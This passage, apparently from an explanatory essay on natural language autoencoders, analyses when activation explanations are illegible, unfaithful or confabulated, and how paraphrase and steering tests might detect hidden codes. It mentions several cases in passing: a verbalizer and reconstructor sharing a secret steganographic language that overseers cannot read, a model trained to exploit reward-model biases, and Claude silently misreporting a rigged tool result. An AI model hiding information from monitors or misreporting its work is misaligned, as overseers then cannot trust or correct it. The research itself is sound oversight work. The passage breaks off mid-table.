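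This reader learns nothing from the garbled texts, but the swapped texts mislead them into making worse guesses than they would with no explanation.

Text can be false without encoding anything. Suppose another verbalizer ignores the activation and always writes "dog". Its text carries no information about the activation, so a trained reconstructor can do no better than return the average activation, which gives an FVE of 0. The plain-English reader is right a quarter of the time and otherwise has an error of 2, so their average error is 1.5 and their FVE is −1.

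### What the average score can hide

An explanation can be true and still score low with the plain-English reader. Suppose a verbalizer writes "a pet" for the dog and the cat, and "a farm animal" for the horse and the sheep. These texts are true but vague. The best guess for a reader who sees "a pet" is halfway between the dog and the cat, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and an FVE of 0.33.

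Another verbalizer might name the right animal three times in four and use the swapped name otherwise. Its average error would also be 0.5, so it would have the same FVE of 0.33. We can't tell from the score alone whether a text is vague and true or specific and sometimes false.

If 5/8 of the texts are honest and 3/8 are swapped, the average error is 3/8 × 2 = 3/4 and the FVE is 0, the same as for the garbled texts. But each garbled text has an error of 3/4, while in the mixture the honest texts have an error of 0 and the swapped texts have an error of 2. Researchers who reported only the average could not tell whether their explanations were useless or a mix of useful and misleading ones.

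A more cautious reader can recover some information from the mixture. Suppose they know that 3/8 of the texts are false, but not which ones or what the false names stand for. They could put a weight of 5/8 on the named animal and 1/8 on each of the others. Their error would be about 0.19 when the text is true and 1.19 when it is false, for an average of 0.56 and an FVE of 0.25. Caution doesn't help with the garbled texts. The harm a false text does depends on how much the reader trusts it, which is a practical reason to distinguish the two failures.

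The trained reconstructor can also help separate the cases. In the mixture, "dog" stands for the dog 5/8 of the time and the sheep 3/8 of the time, so even a reconstructor that has learned these odds scores only 0.38, compared with 1 on the garbled texts. But if the verbalizer left the period off its swapped texts, the reconstructor could learn to tell them from the honest ones and score 1 on the mixture too. Both readers' average scores would then match those for the garbled texts, and only the individual errors would distinguish the two cases.

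### Texts with both faults

If "illegible" covers clear text with hidden information as well as text that nobody can read, the swapped texts are both illegible and unfaithful. When the verbalizer writes "cat" for the dog activation, the reader forms a false belief, and only the reconstructor can recover from the text that the animal is a dog. The garbled texts are only illegible. The verbalizer that always writes "dog" is unfaithful three times in four, but its texts contain no hidden information.

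Under these definitions, illegibility and unfaithfulness are separate properties that can occur together. Whether they overlap depends partly on what counts as illegible. If only text that nobody can read counts, they can't overlap, because such text makes no claims that could be unfaithful.

A true text can also be illegible, like the earlier pair of sentences about a friendly and a dangerous dog. Suppose the vague verbalizer writes "The passage is about a pet" for the dog and "The passage describes a pet" for the cat, and makes the same change of wording for the horse and the sheep. Every sentence is true, and the plain-English reader still scores 0.33, but the reconstructor can learn what the wording means and score 1. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called visarga argued that an autoencoder must represent everything and hide nothing to recover the original data closely. Another,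 sobellian, replied, correctly at least in principle, that the verbalizer and reconstructor could embed a secret language in English that would lose no information but that people could not interpret.

The table gives the scores for each invented verbalizer.

| Verbalizer | Text for the dog activation | FVE, trained reconstructor | FVE, plain-English reader | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "dog" | 1 | 1 | None |
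| Garbled | "ith" | 1 | 0 | Illegible |
| Swapped | "cat" | 1 | −1.67 | Illegible and unfaithful |
| Always "dog" | "dog" | 0 | −1 | Unfaithful for the other three animals |
| Vague | "a pet" | 0.33 | 0.33 | Incomplete |
| Vague with a hidden code | "The passage is about a pet" | 1 | 0.33 | Illegible |
| 5/8 honest, 3/8 swapped | "dog" or "cat" | 0.38 | 0 | Sometimes unfaithful, partly illegible |

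A real NLA shows some evidence of both faults. The LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. Reinforcement learning raised its FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but a language model judge found that about 90% of the specific claims in the explanations, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the passage.

The post's author then used 400 samples to test which words the reconstructor relied on. Replacing the specifics with others of the same kind, while keeping the topics and style, lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics. In one sample, changing Bing Maps to Stripe and Redmond to Austin lowered it by 0.89. On the NLAs Anthropic released, the average drops were 0.394 and 0.103. The author concludes that the false names carry most of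 the information the reconstructor uses, which would make them somewhat like "cat" used for the dog.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this. The replacements changed correct specifics along with false ones, so losing the correct ones may account for part of the drop. A false name can also tell an ordinary reader something. In the post's example, an explanation mentions James where the passage has Mike, but a reader would still learn that the passage is about a man. The result also comes from a first post, and the full paper is still in preparation.

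The author then trained the same NLA with an extra reward for names and numbers that appear word for word in the source text. After 800 steps, the score on this check had risen from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE had barely moved, from 0.413 to 0.419. So this NLA didn't need so many false names to reconstruct the activations as well as it did. But the check only matches strings, so a name from the source would earn the reward even in a false sentence.

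### Signalling games

Lewis's signalling games (*Convention*, 1969) help explain why the trained reconstructor does equally well with honest, garbled and swapped texts. In an NLA, the activation is the state the sender sees, the explanation is the signal, and the reconstruction is the receiver's action.

With four states and four signals, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to give each state its own signal. All 24 work perfectly as long as the receiver has learned the matching list, so the players have no reason to prefer one to another. Once they have settled on a list, neither gains by changing it alone. If the sender switched "dog" and "cat", the receiver would get both animals wrong.

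Suppose the four signals are the English words "dog", "cat", "horse" and "sheep". Only one of the 24 lists gives every animal its English name. A trained reconstructor scores 1 with every list. The plain-English reader scores 1 with the English list, −0.33 with the six lists that get exactly two names right, −1 with the eight that get one right, and −1.67 with the nine that get none right. A perfect reconstruction therefore shows that the pair has a working convention, but not which one. A commenter called lern_too_spel made much the same point in the Hacker News discussion.

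The warm start and the KL penalty both push an NLA's convention toward English. The stability of conventions should help too, because a verbalizer that changes a word's meaning by itself will lose reward until the reconstructor catches up. But if the warm start taught the pair to use a word wrongly, the same stability could preserve the mistake, because the reconstruction score would put little pressure on either half to correct it.

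If we strictly apply Lewis's view that a signal means whatever the pair using it has settled on, "cat" means dog in the swapped pair's language, and the text "cat" correctly describes the dog activation. The description is false only in English. Calling an explanation unfaithful or illegible therefore assumes a particular reader.

### Which reader counts

This raises an objection to any definition of faithfulness that depends on how someone reads the text. If each activation has a different text, some decoder can always turn the texts into correct descriptions. For the swapped verbalizer, that decoder could be a list of four corrections. If researchers can choose the decoder after seeing the texts, they can call any sufficiently informative explanation faithful, including the garbled ones.

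The natural reply is that we have to decide in advance how the reader interprets words. The plain-English reader scores −1.67 on the swapped texts only because they are not allowed to learn a new meaning for "cat". An ordinary reading also keeps the meanings of words fixed.

A second reconstructor is a reader of this kind only if it learned what the words mean from somewhere other than the verbalizer's texts. Otherwise, it can't test whether the texts work as English. The independent reconstructor that Dingeto uses should expose conventions that only the original pair shares. But a new reconstructor trained on the same verbalizer's texts, paired with the true activations, can learn the code too. In the four-animal example, it would learn that "cat" goes with e1 and score 1.

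Researchers who train agents to cooperate have worked on a similar problem. Denamganaï cites Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents to use signals with only grounded meaning so that they can work with partners they have never met. A verbalizer also changes partners, from a reconstructor during training to people afterward, but nothing in NLA training prepares it for the change.

Denamganaï also tested the most favorable reader available, the NLA's own reconstructor. It may have learned private conventions shared with the model that writes the explanations, and the test compares its output with the true activation, which no human monitor sees. The test picked an activation's own explanation over explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it picked the original explanation over a copy with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation only 60.2% of the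 time. With a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, so it could easily be luck.

The test also relies on the original explanations being true, although NLA explanations often contain confabulations. Still, it suggests that an explanation can identify its activation perfectly even when a false claim in it barely affects the reconstruction. Denamganaï attributes this to the training, which never requires an explanation to rule out a false alternative.

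We also have to decide how much the fixed reader may know about explanations in general. On Hacker News, one user complained that the explanations for Meta's Llama model made no sense. An employee of Neuronpedia, which hosts a public tool for trying NLAs, agreed that they were often poor but added that reading them takes some practice. The Llama explanations usually have three paragraphs, which describe in turn the whole context, a sentence or phrase, and the last token. A reader who knows this will understand more. It seems fair to let the fixed reader know it, because it tells them where to look without changing what any word means.

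Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving less weight to individual claims. This helps when false details stay close to the truth, but it discards accurate details. In the four-animal example, suppose a verbalizer swaps the dog with the cat and the horse with the sheep. A literal reader scores −1.67, while a reader who takes "cat" to mean only "some kind of pet" scores 0.33, because the theme is still right. But the thematic reader also scores only 0.33 on the honest texts, where the literal reader scores 1. If the names instead shift in a cycle, as in the first swapped verbalizer, half the themes are wrong too, and the thematic reader scores −0.33.

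### Concepts that have no words

Assuming an English reader is limiting, because a model may represent things that English has no word for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, though they call this concern speculative. They give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They don't know whether an NLA would reveal this kind of information, but they say this hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far.

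Suppose the fourth activation stands for something with no English name, and the verbalizer names the three animals correctly but writes "florp" for the fourth. The plain-English reader treats "florp" as garble and guesses the average, so their overall FVE is 0.75, although "florp" may be the most accurate label available. If the verbalizer instead writes "horse", the nearest thing with a name, the reader is wrong every time the fourth activation comes up, and their FVE falls to 0.33. The verbalizer could also write something vague, such as "not a dog, a cat or a horse". A concept without a word can therefore lead to an illegible, unfaithful or incomplete explanation.

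A definition that fixes the reader's vocabulary will always favor familiar words, even though the field's most interesting discoveries may need new ones. Researchers could reduce this bias by giving the reader a glossary that explains new terms in plain English. But a glossary could also make the swapped texts pass, with an entry stating that "cat" means dog. Researchers would have to write the glossary before testing the explanations and show it to everyone who uses them. The test result would then apply to the explanations and the glossary together, and a reader without the glossary could still be misled.

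### Omission

Leaving something out doesn't by itself make a text illegible or unfaithful. "A pet" is true of the dog activation, and it omits which pet it is rather than hiding it. Every explanation leaves out a great deal, and the length limit forces NLAs to do so.

The plain-English reader's score doesn't show whether information is missing or hidden. It is 0.33 on the vague texts whether or not the choice between "is about" and "describes" carries a code. The trained reconstructor's score does distinguish the two cases, because it is 0.33 when the information is missing and 1 when it is hidden. This comparison is less decisive in a real NLA, where an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unrecovered. Some of that information may be missing from the explanation, and some may be there in a form the reconstructor can't use.

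The information may also be absent from the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network explicitly mentioned reward-model biases. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. Earlier work on the same model had not found features for reward-model bias in later layers either, so the later layer's activations may not have contained that information.

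Another of their results is harder to interpret. In a safety test that gives Claude Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote openly that it might be in a test. The explanations mentioned this less often than the model's responses did. This seems to be mainly because the researchers sampled only fifty tokens from each long response. But even the explanations of tokens right next to where the model wrote about being tested didn't mention it. The verbalizer may have omitted it, or the activations at those tokens may not have contained it.

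An omission does harm when a reader takes it to mean that the omitted thing is absent. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of a suspicious explanation as exoneration. How much that absence should reassure anyone depends on how often the verbalizer mentions something that is there. As an invented example, suppose that a model is being deceptive in 10% of cases, and that the explanation mentions deception in 30% of those cases and in 2% of the others. If an explanation doesn't mention deception, the chance that the model is being deceptive falls only from 10% to about 7%.

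## Can rewriting an explanation reveal a hidden encoding?

In the four-animal example, comparing the trained reconstructor with a plain-English reader showed whether a vague explanation contained hidden information or just left it out. Real NLAs don't allow this comparison, because nobody can turn a paragraph into several thousand numbers by hand. Researchers can instead reword an explanation without changing its meaning, give it to the same trained reconstructor and see how far the FVE falls. The FVE should stay about the same if the reconstructor relies on the meaning. A large drop means that the reconstructor was relying on something the rewrite destroyed, such as the exact wording.

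The verbalizer writes "The passage is about a pet" for the dog and "The passage describes a pet" for the cat, and uses the same code for the farm animals. Its reconstructor decodes the wording and gets an FVE of 1. If a paraphraser picks one of the two wordings at random, the reconstructor returns the right animal half the time, with no error, and the wrong one half the time, with an error of 2. The average error is then 1, so the FVE falls to 1 − 1/0.75 ≈ −0.33. The same paraphrasing would not change the FVE of a verbalizer that named the animal, because its reconstructor ignores the choice between "is about" and "describes".

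The size of the drop doesn't measure how much was hidden. The meaning of these texts is enough for a score of 0.33, but the reconstructor scores lower because it still relies on the wording, which is now random. If the paraphraser had used a phrase new to the reconstructor, such as "A pet appears in the passage", the reconstructor's output might have fallen halfway between the two animals and scored 0.33.

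### Small drops and large drops

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote their NLAs' explanations in several ways. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. The FVE fell substantially when they removed claims that contradicted each other, or when they summarized the explanation in two or three sentences. These larger drops may have grown late in training.

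Using several kinds of rewrite helps because a code can be in a text's order or its wording. Four snippets can be arranged in 24 orders, so a verbalizer could send any of 24 messages without changing a word. Shuffling the snippets would destroy this code, but paraphrasing them in order would leave it intact. Paraphrasing disturbs codes that depend on word choice, and translation disturbs them more.

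Translation also requires the reconstructor to understand French. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev found that descriptions from a verbalizer trained only on English were almost useless for identifying the language of a text, with accuracy between 50.7% and 54.8% on a yes-or-no question. Adding multilingual training text raised this to between 78.5% and 85.5%. He tested a model that writes descriptions, not one that reads them, but his result shows that skills learned in English may not carry over to other languages. A large drop after translation could so have meant simply that the reconstructor's French was poor. The drop was small, however, so most of what the reconstructor used must have been present in both versions.

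An explanation could still contain a small hidden code even if paraphrasing it lowers the FVE only slightly. Suppose a model's intention to deceive accounts for 0.5% of the variance in its activations, and the verbalizer signals it only by choosing between two synonyms. If a paraphrase removed the signal and the reconstructor used the average value instead, the FVE would fall by about 0.005. That drop would be hard to distinguish from the losses caused by ordinary imperfect paraphrasing, although the missing information might be what an auditor most wanted. A more sensitive test would apply a probe for deception to the activations reconstructed from the explanation before and after the rewrite.

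It also matters whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) used a language model to compare samples of paraphrases with the originals and check whether the facts had survived.

### Lost content or a broken code?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the large drops in FVE to lost information, since a summary leaves out most of a long explanation and a coherence rewrite deletes claims. They therefore expected FVE to fall and don't consider this clear evidence of steganography.

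Other experiments show how a summary could increase reconstruction error this much without disrupting a hidden encoding. The LessWrong post *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes tests on an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 12B. Its explanations nearly always follow the same three-paragraph format as the Llama ones, ending with a paragraph about the final token. Removing that paragraph increased the error much more than removing the other two together. A summary that shortened the last paragraph would therefore increase the error substantially even if every word had its ordinary meaning. In another set of tests, *NLA thought anchors*, the first sentence mattered most, so the most important part may vary between NLAs or kinds of text.

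The summary result alone can't confirm the lost-information account, because a summary changes both the content and the wording. The widening gap can't confirm it either, because it has two possible causes. As training goes on, explanations carry more information that the reconstructor can use, so a summary can lose more, but a developing code would also widen the gap. The paraphrase result is more helpful, because paraphrasing should also have broken any code in the wording that was behind the summary's large drop, and it caused only a small drop.

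Researchers could separate the effect of lost content from the effect of new wording by listing the claims a summary omits and deleting only those from the original. Suppose an explanation scores 0.70 and its summary 0.45. If the original with those claims deleted also scores 0.45, lost content can explain the whole drop. If it scores 0.60, the other 0.15 comes from the change in wording. The rewording may have removed a hidden code, or summaries may differ from the text the reconstructor was trained on.

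The coherence rewrites are harder to interpret, because the information they remove may also have been hidden from an ordinary reader. Suppose an activation lies halfway between the dog and the cat, at (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the verbalizer writes "The passage is about a dog. The passage is about a cat." A reconstructor could learn to treat this contradiction as a blend and return the activation exactly. A coherence rewrite would delete one of the sentences, and the reconstructor would return a pure dog or a pure cat, for an error of 0.5. The rewrite has removed information, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say. But an ordinary reader of the original would have seen two incompatible claims and missed the blend unless they guessed the convention.

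### Codes that survive a paraphrase

Paraphrasing does not expose a code that swaps the meanings of words, as the Opposite Day objection implied. If "dog" stands for the sheep and a paraphraser changes it to "hound", the reconstructor will probably still return the sheep, because it began as a copy of a language model that already treated "hound" and "dog" as similar. Changing "dog" to the French "chien" would probably give the same result.

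The test can also miss encodings in proper names, because paraphrasers and translators usually leave names unchanged. This matters for NLAs like the one for Qwen 3.6-27B, whose reconstructor seemed to rely heavily on false names. If an NLA used "James" to mean something other than a man called James, a French translation would probably keep the name, and the hidden meaning would survive.

Garbled text causes a different problem, because it has no meaning for a paraphraser to keep. The paraphraser might copy "ith ;; dorv 77 barkel ith" unchanged, which would preserve the score, or replace it with readable text, which would sharply lower the score. *NLA thought anchors* found garbled tokens, repetition and blocks of emoji only in explanations of activations from incorrect responses. If garbled explanations are concentrated in cases like these, an average over ordinary text may hide them.

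### Editing an explanation to steer the model

A stronger test changes the meaning of an explanation on purpose and checks whether the target model's behavior changes to match. Researchers edit the explanation in plain English, run both versions through the reconstructor and subtract one result from the other:

Δ = AR(z_edit) − AR(z)

They then steer the target model, which means adding a vector to its activation while it is processing text:

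h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here z is the original explanation, z_edit is the edited one, and h is the target model's activation. The strength α sets the length of the push relative to h, so at α = 0.5 the push is half as long as h.

An honest verbalizer describes the dog activation as "dog". If we change the text to "horse", Δ is (−1, 0, 1, 0), which points from the dog to the horse. At α = 1, the new activation is about (0.29, 0, 0.71, 0), which is mostly horse. At α = 0.5, it is about (0.65, 0, 0.35, 0), which is still mostly dog, so a small α may not be enough.

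The swapped pair would fail this test. Its text for the dog activation is "cat", so a researcher who wanted a horse would change "cat" to "horse". But this reconstructor maps "cat" to the dog activation and "horse" to the cat activation. The push would point from the dog to the cat, and the model would write about meowing instead of neighing. The researcher chose the edit using only the words' English meanings, so it works only if the reconstructor's interpretation is close to those meanings.

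The rabbit-to-mouse edit was a test of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They steered Claude Opus 4.6 only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan for the rhyme may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens or be imperfectly reconstructed.

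They also tried replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited explanation, scaled to the original length. This did not change Opus 4.6's behavior, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failure to steer is weak evidence of a hidden encoding, since the same method can fail on one model and work on another.

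Subtracting one reconstruction from the other tolerates more error than replacing the activation, because errors common to both reconstructions cancel out. Everything else they share cancels too, so a success is evidence only about the edited words. The explanation's invented line about a white jacket appears in both versions and therefore contributes little or nothing to the difference. We can't tell from the new rhyme whether the reconstructor gives that line its ordinary meaning, or uses it at all.

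The formula also scales Δ to a chosen length, however small it was originally. So a successful edit shows that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moves the reconstruction in the right direction, but not how much the reconstruction depends on the word. Researchers can measure that more directly by deleting or negating single claims.

### From reward to penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out another weakness in the rabbit experiment. The edited explanation contains the word "mouse" many times, so the push may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not the explanation had described a plan.

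Their second experiment avoids this. A user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the instructions before the conversation) contains a formula that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without the formula, but almost always gives an even one with it. It never mentions the reward, though the NLA's explanations do.

The researchers changed the explanations to state that even numbers are penalized. They made this edit at the last character of the formula's closing tag, where the model strongly represents the reward, and averaged the resulting steering vector over five explanations. In ten repetitions with new explanations, steering at that one token produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The answers contain neither "reward" nor "penalty", so making a word from the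 edit more likely can't explain the change. The reconstructor seems to treat the difference between a reward and a penalty roughly as an English reader would.

Another possible explanation is that a push toward "penalty" makes the model more likely to follow instructions in general, and here following the user's instruction means giving an odd number. A random vector doesn't control for this. In a better control, the user would ask for an even number and the formula would also reward even numbers. If the push makes the model represent even numbers as penalized, it should give fewer of them, but if the push only makes the model more likely to follow instructions, it should keep giving them.

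Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small changes to the prompt affect whether the model gives even numbers, and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface for developers.

### Paraphrasing during training

Rewording explanations during training, as phire suggests, could also prevent codes. A stricter version would use several paraphrasing models unrelated to the target. The verbalizer, the reconstructor and the target all start from the same model, so they may share associations that an unrelated paraphraser would be less likely to preserve than one from the same family. The extra compute should be small compared with training two large models by reinforcement learning.

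Several paraphrasers in a row can disrupt a code that is repeated often enough to survive one. Suppose a verbalizer signals yes or no by making the same two-way choice of wording 25 times, and a paraphraser keeps each choice with probability 0.6 and reverses it otherwise. A reconstructor that goes by the majority would still be right about 85% of the time. With two such paraphrasers in a row, each choice ends up unchanged with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the majority is right only about 58% of the time.

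Paraphrasing explanations during training would not stop a pair from hiding information in what the explanations mean, however many faithful paraphrasers were used. It would also make the paraphrase test less useful afterward. Training would have selected explanations that pass the test, so a good result would show that training worked as intended but reveal little about any remaining code. Researchers would need to keep another test out of training, such as steering with edited explanations.

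Kantamneni, a co-author of the NLA paper, wrote in an online discussion that adding such transformations to training "seems reasonable to explore" as a preventative measure.

The table shows how each test should respond to four kinds of code. The last row covers prevention rather than detection.

| Test | Garbled text | Order of the snippets | Choice of wording | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
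| Shuffling | Detects it only if order matters | Detects it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |
| Paraphrase | Unclear, since there is no meaning to keep | Detects it only if the paraphraser reorders | Detects it unless the code is small or repetitive | Usually does not detect it |
| Translation into French | Unclear, since there is no meaning to keep | Does not detect it | Detects it unless the code is small or uses names | Usually does not detect it |
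| Summary or coherence rewrite | Score may drop, but the cause is ambiguous | Score may drop, but the cause is ambiguous | Score may drop, but the cause is ambiguous | Score may drop, but the cause is ambiguous |
| Steering with an edited explanation | No words to edit | Does not detect it | Does not detect it if both versions keep the wording | Can detect it, for the edited words only |
| Paraphrasing during training | Discourages it unless paraphrasers copy it | Discourages it only if paraphrasers reorder | Discourages it | Does not prevent it |

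## When a readable explanation is false, what is it false about?

Steering with an edited explanation can show that a reconstructor interprets "rabbit" or "penalty" roughly as an English reader would, but it doesn't show that the word was accurate in the explanation. Whether a readable claim is true depends on what the reader compares it with. The claim may be false of the passage the model read, of the activation, or of the computation that produced the output.

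### The passage, the activation and the computation

Suppose a passage describes a borzoi, a breed of dog, asleep on a windowsill beside an open tin of tuna. A model represents the borzoi as a cat, and when a user asks what to feed the animal, it suggests tuna. As a description of the activation, "the animal is a cat" is true and "the animal is a dog" is false, even though the passage describes a dog. "The model suggests tuna because it represents the animal as a cat" is a claim about the computation. This claim could be false even though the model does represent a cat, since the word "tuna" in the passage may have prompted the suggestion. Researchers could test the claim by replacing the representation of a cat with that of a dog and checking whether the model still suggests tuna.

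A mistake similar to the cat one happened with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a case where the model had answered in Russian, the explanations described the user as really being a native Russian speaker. They did so even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". A fact-checker who had only the prompt would call the claim about the user unsupported.

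But the claim was probably right about the activation. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later switched to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with responses in the original language. This suggests that the model's representation of the user contributed to the switch, though only intervening on that representation would test this directly.

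In another case, the researchers checked a claim about the computation. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the mismatch. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and its earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

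The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The graph supports the claim about the earlier answer but doesn't show whether "deception" describes the state well.

Most measurements of confabulation check claims only against the passage, because anyone can read it. The resulting rate can overestimate or underestimate how many claims are wrong about the activation. Suppose a judge finds that the passage supports 70 of 100 claims, so the confabulation rate is 30%. If 5 of the 30 unsupported claims correctly describe how the model misread the passage, and 20 of the 70 supported claims are lucky guesses about details missing from the activation, then 45 claims have no basis in the activation. If 20 of the unsupported claims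 correctly describe a misreading and only 2 of the supported claims are lucky guesses, then 12 claims have no basis in it.

### How often NLAs are wrong about the passage

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted checkable claims from each explanation and judged how specific they were and whether the passage supported them. The researchers consider this judge generally reliable, but it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

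Some claims describe a theme, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records". Others give specific details, such as the name of a person or thing (for example, a Korean historical figure called Jungjong) or a supposed quotation. The passages supported the themes more often than the details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, the NLA's explanation of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is the Korean title of the dynasty's official annals, so the model may well have represented it while reading about such records. The judge would count the claim as false whether or not the model did so.

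The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all claims are true, and that 60% of true claims recur but only 30% of false ones do. A claim that recurs then has a two-in-three chance of being true.

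Ten explanations are not independent, though. The same verbalizer writes all of them from activations that probably have much in common, so it can repeat a habitual wrong guess. A misreading by the model can also persist from token to token, as the references to Russian did. Repetition is therefore good evidence that something in the activations is stable, but weaker evidence that the passage supports the claim.

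Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these results apply only to claims about the input text, not to claims about the model's thinking.

### Where the false details might come from

Because the rate of false claims stayed flat, reinforcement learning is a less likely source of the invented details. The warm start is another possible source. According to Šekrst and Geld, the NLA researchers acknowledge that Claude's summaries may introduce a bias that reinforcement learning does not overcome.

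The warm start could plausibly cause confabulation. Claude has the whole snippet when it writes a summary, so it can include a name or quotation that the activation at the last token no longer contains. The verbalizer has to produce that summary from the activation alone. If the activation encodes only that the passage concerns a Korean king, the verbalizer can learn which names are likely but not which one is correct. Summaries that always name the king don't train it to write "some Korean king", so its explanation gives one of the likely names as fact.

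This would explain why false details tend to fit the theme, but not why they remain after later training, since a wrong name should often make the reconstruction worse.

### Deleting one claim at a time

To test whether the reconstructor could help separate true claims from false ones, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. They also note that the difference between true and false claims might be expected to reduce confabulation during training, but it did not.

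Šekrst and Geld interpret the result differently. They argue that a claim scores well when its wording brings the reconstructor close to the right activation, and that true claims score better because they usually bring it closest. If the score measured truth, they say, related and unrelated false claims would score the same.

That last step doesn't follow, because a false claim can contain some truth. "The text mentions King Sejong" is false of a passage about King Jungjong, but it still conveys that the passage is about a Joseon king. A reconstructor that responded to partial truth would show the same pattern as one that responded only to closeness. Šekrst and Geld are right that the deletion test can't show that the reconstructor distinguishes truth from closeness.

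Repetition also complicates the test. If an explanation mentions Korean history in three snippets, deleting one mention may barely change the reconstruction, even though the claim is true and the reconstructor uses it.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The experiment tested 1,517 specific claims from explanations of web text, using the NLA that Anthropic released for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

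These shares depend on careful editing. When Dingeto first compared two models as editors, one made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits changed nearby text as well as the claim, which made claims look about seven times as important to the reconstruction as they were. The editor Dingeto used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Even so, Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound. In a control, the method identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so it probably misses many claims the reconstruction depends on.

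Larger changes to the text had much larger effects. Masking the content words left only 4% of the original score, while replacing words with synonyms left 83%. The reconstructor therefore relies heavily on the content words as a group but seldom on any one specific claim. Dingeto concludes that it responds to the gist of the text.

This seems to conflict with the LessWrong post on the Qwen 3.6-27B NLA, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, where replacing names, numbers and quotations lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. But that drop came from replacing all the specifics at once. Suppose an explanation has 15 specific details, and changing any one of them lowers the score by 0.015. No single detail would pass even Dingeto's lowest threshold, but changing all 15 could lower the score by 0.225 if the effects add up. The experiments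 also used different scores and editing methods, so this may not fully account for the difference.

Many of the specifics may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover facts about the passage from a single activation. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18% of the time. These results support the idea that the verbalizer fills in details it can't read, but they don't prove that the facts were absent, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

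### False words that the reconstruction needs

Nobody knows exactly what a real model's activation contains, so Dingeto also built a small artificial setting. Its simple stories follow a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto records a small language model's activation as it reads each story, after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The activation can't reveal the activity or ending, because the model hasn't reached them yet and Dingeto chooses them at random.

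The verbalizer fills in all five details anyway. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, then juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94 but got four of the five wrong.

| Part of the story | True value | Explanation | Could the activation contain it? | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | Yes | 0.10 |
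| Object | compass | mirror | Yes | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | No | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | No | 0.00 |

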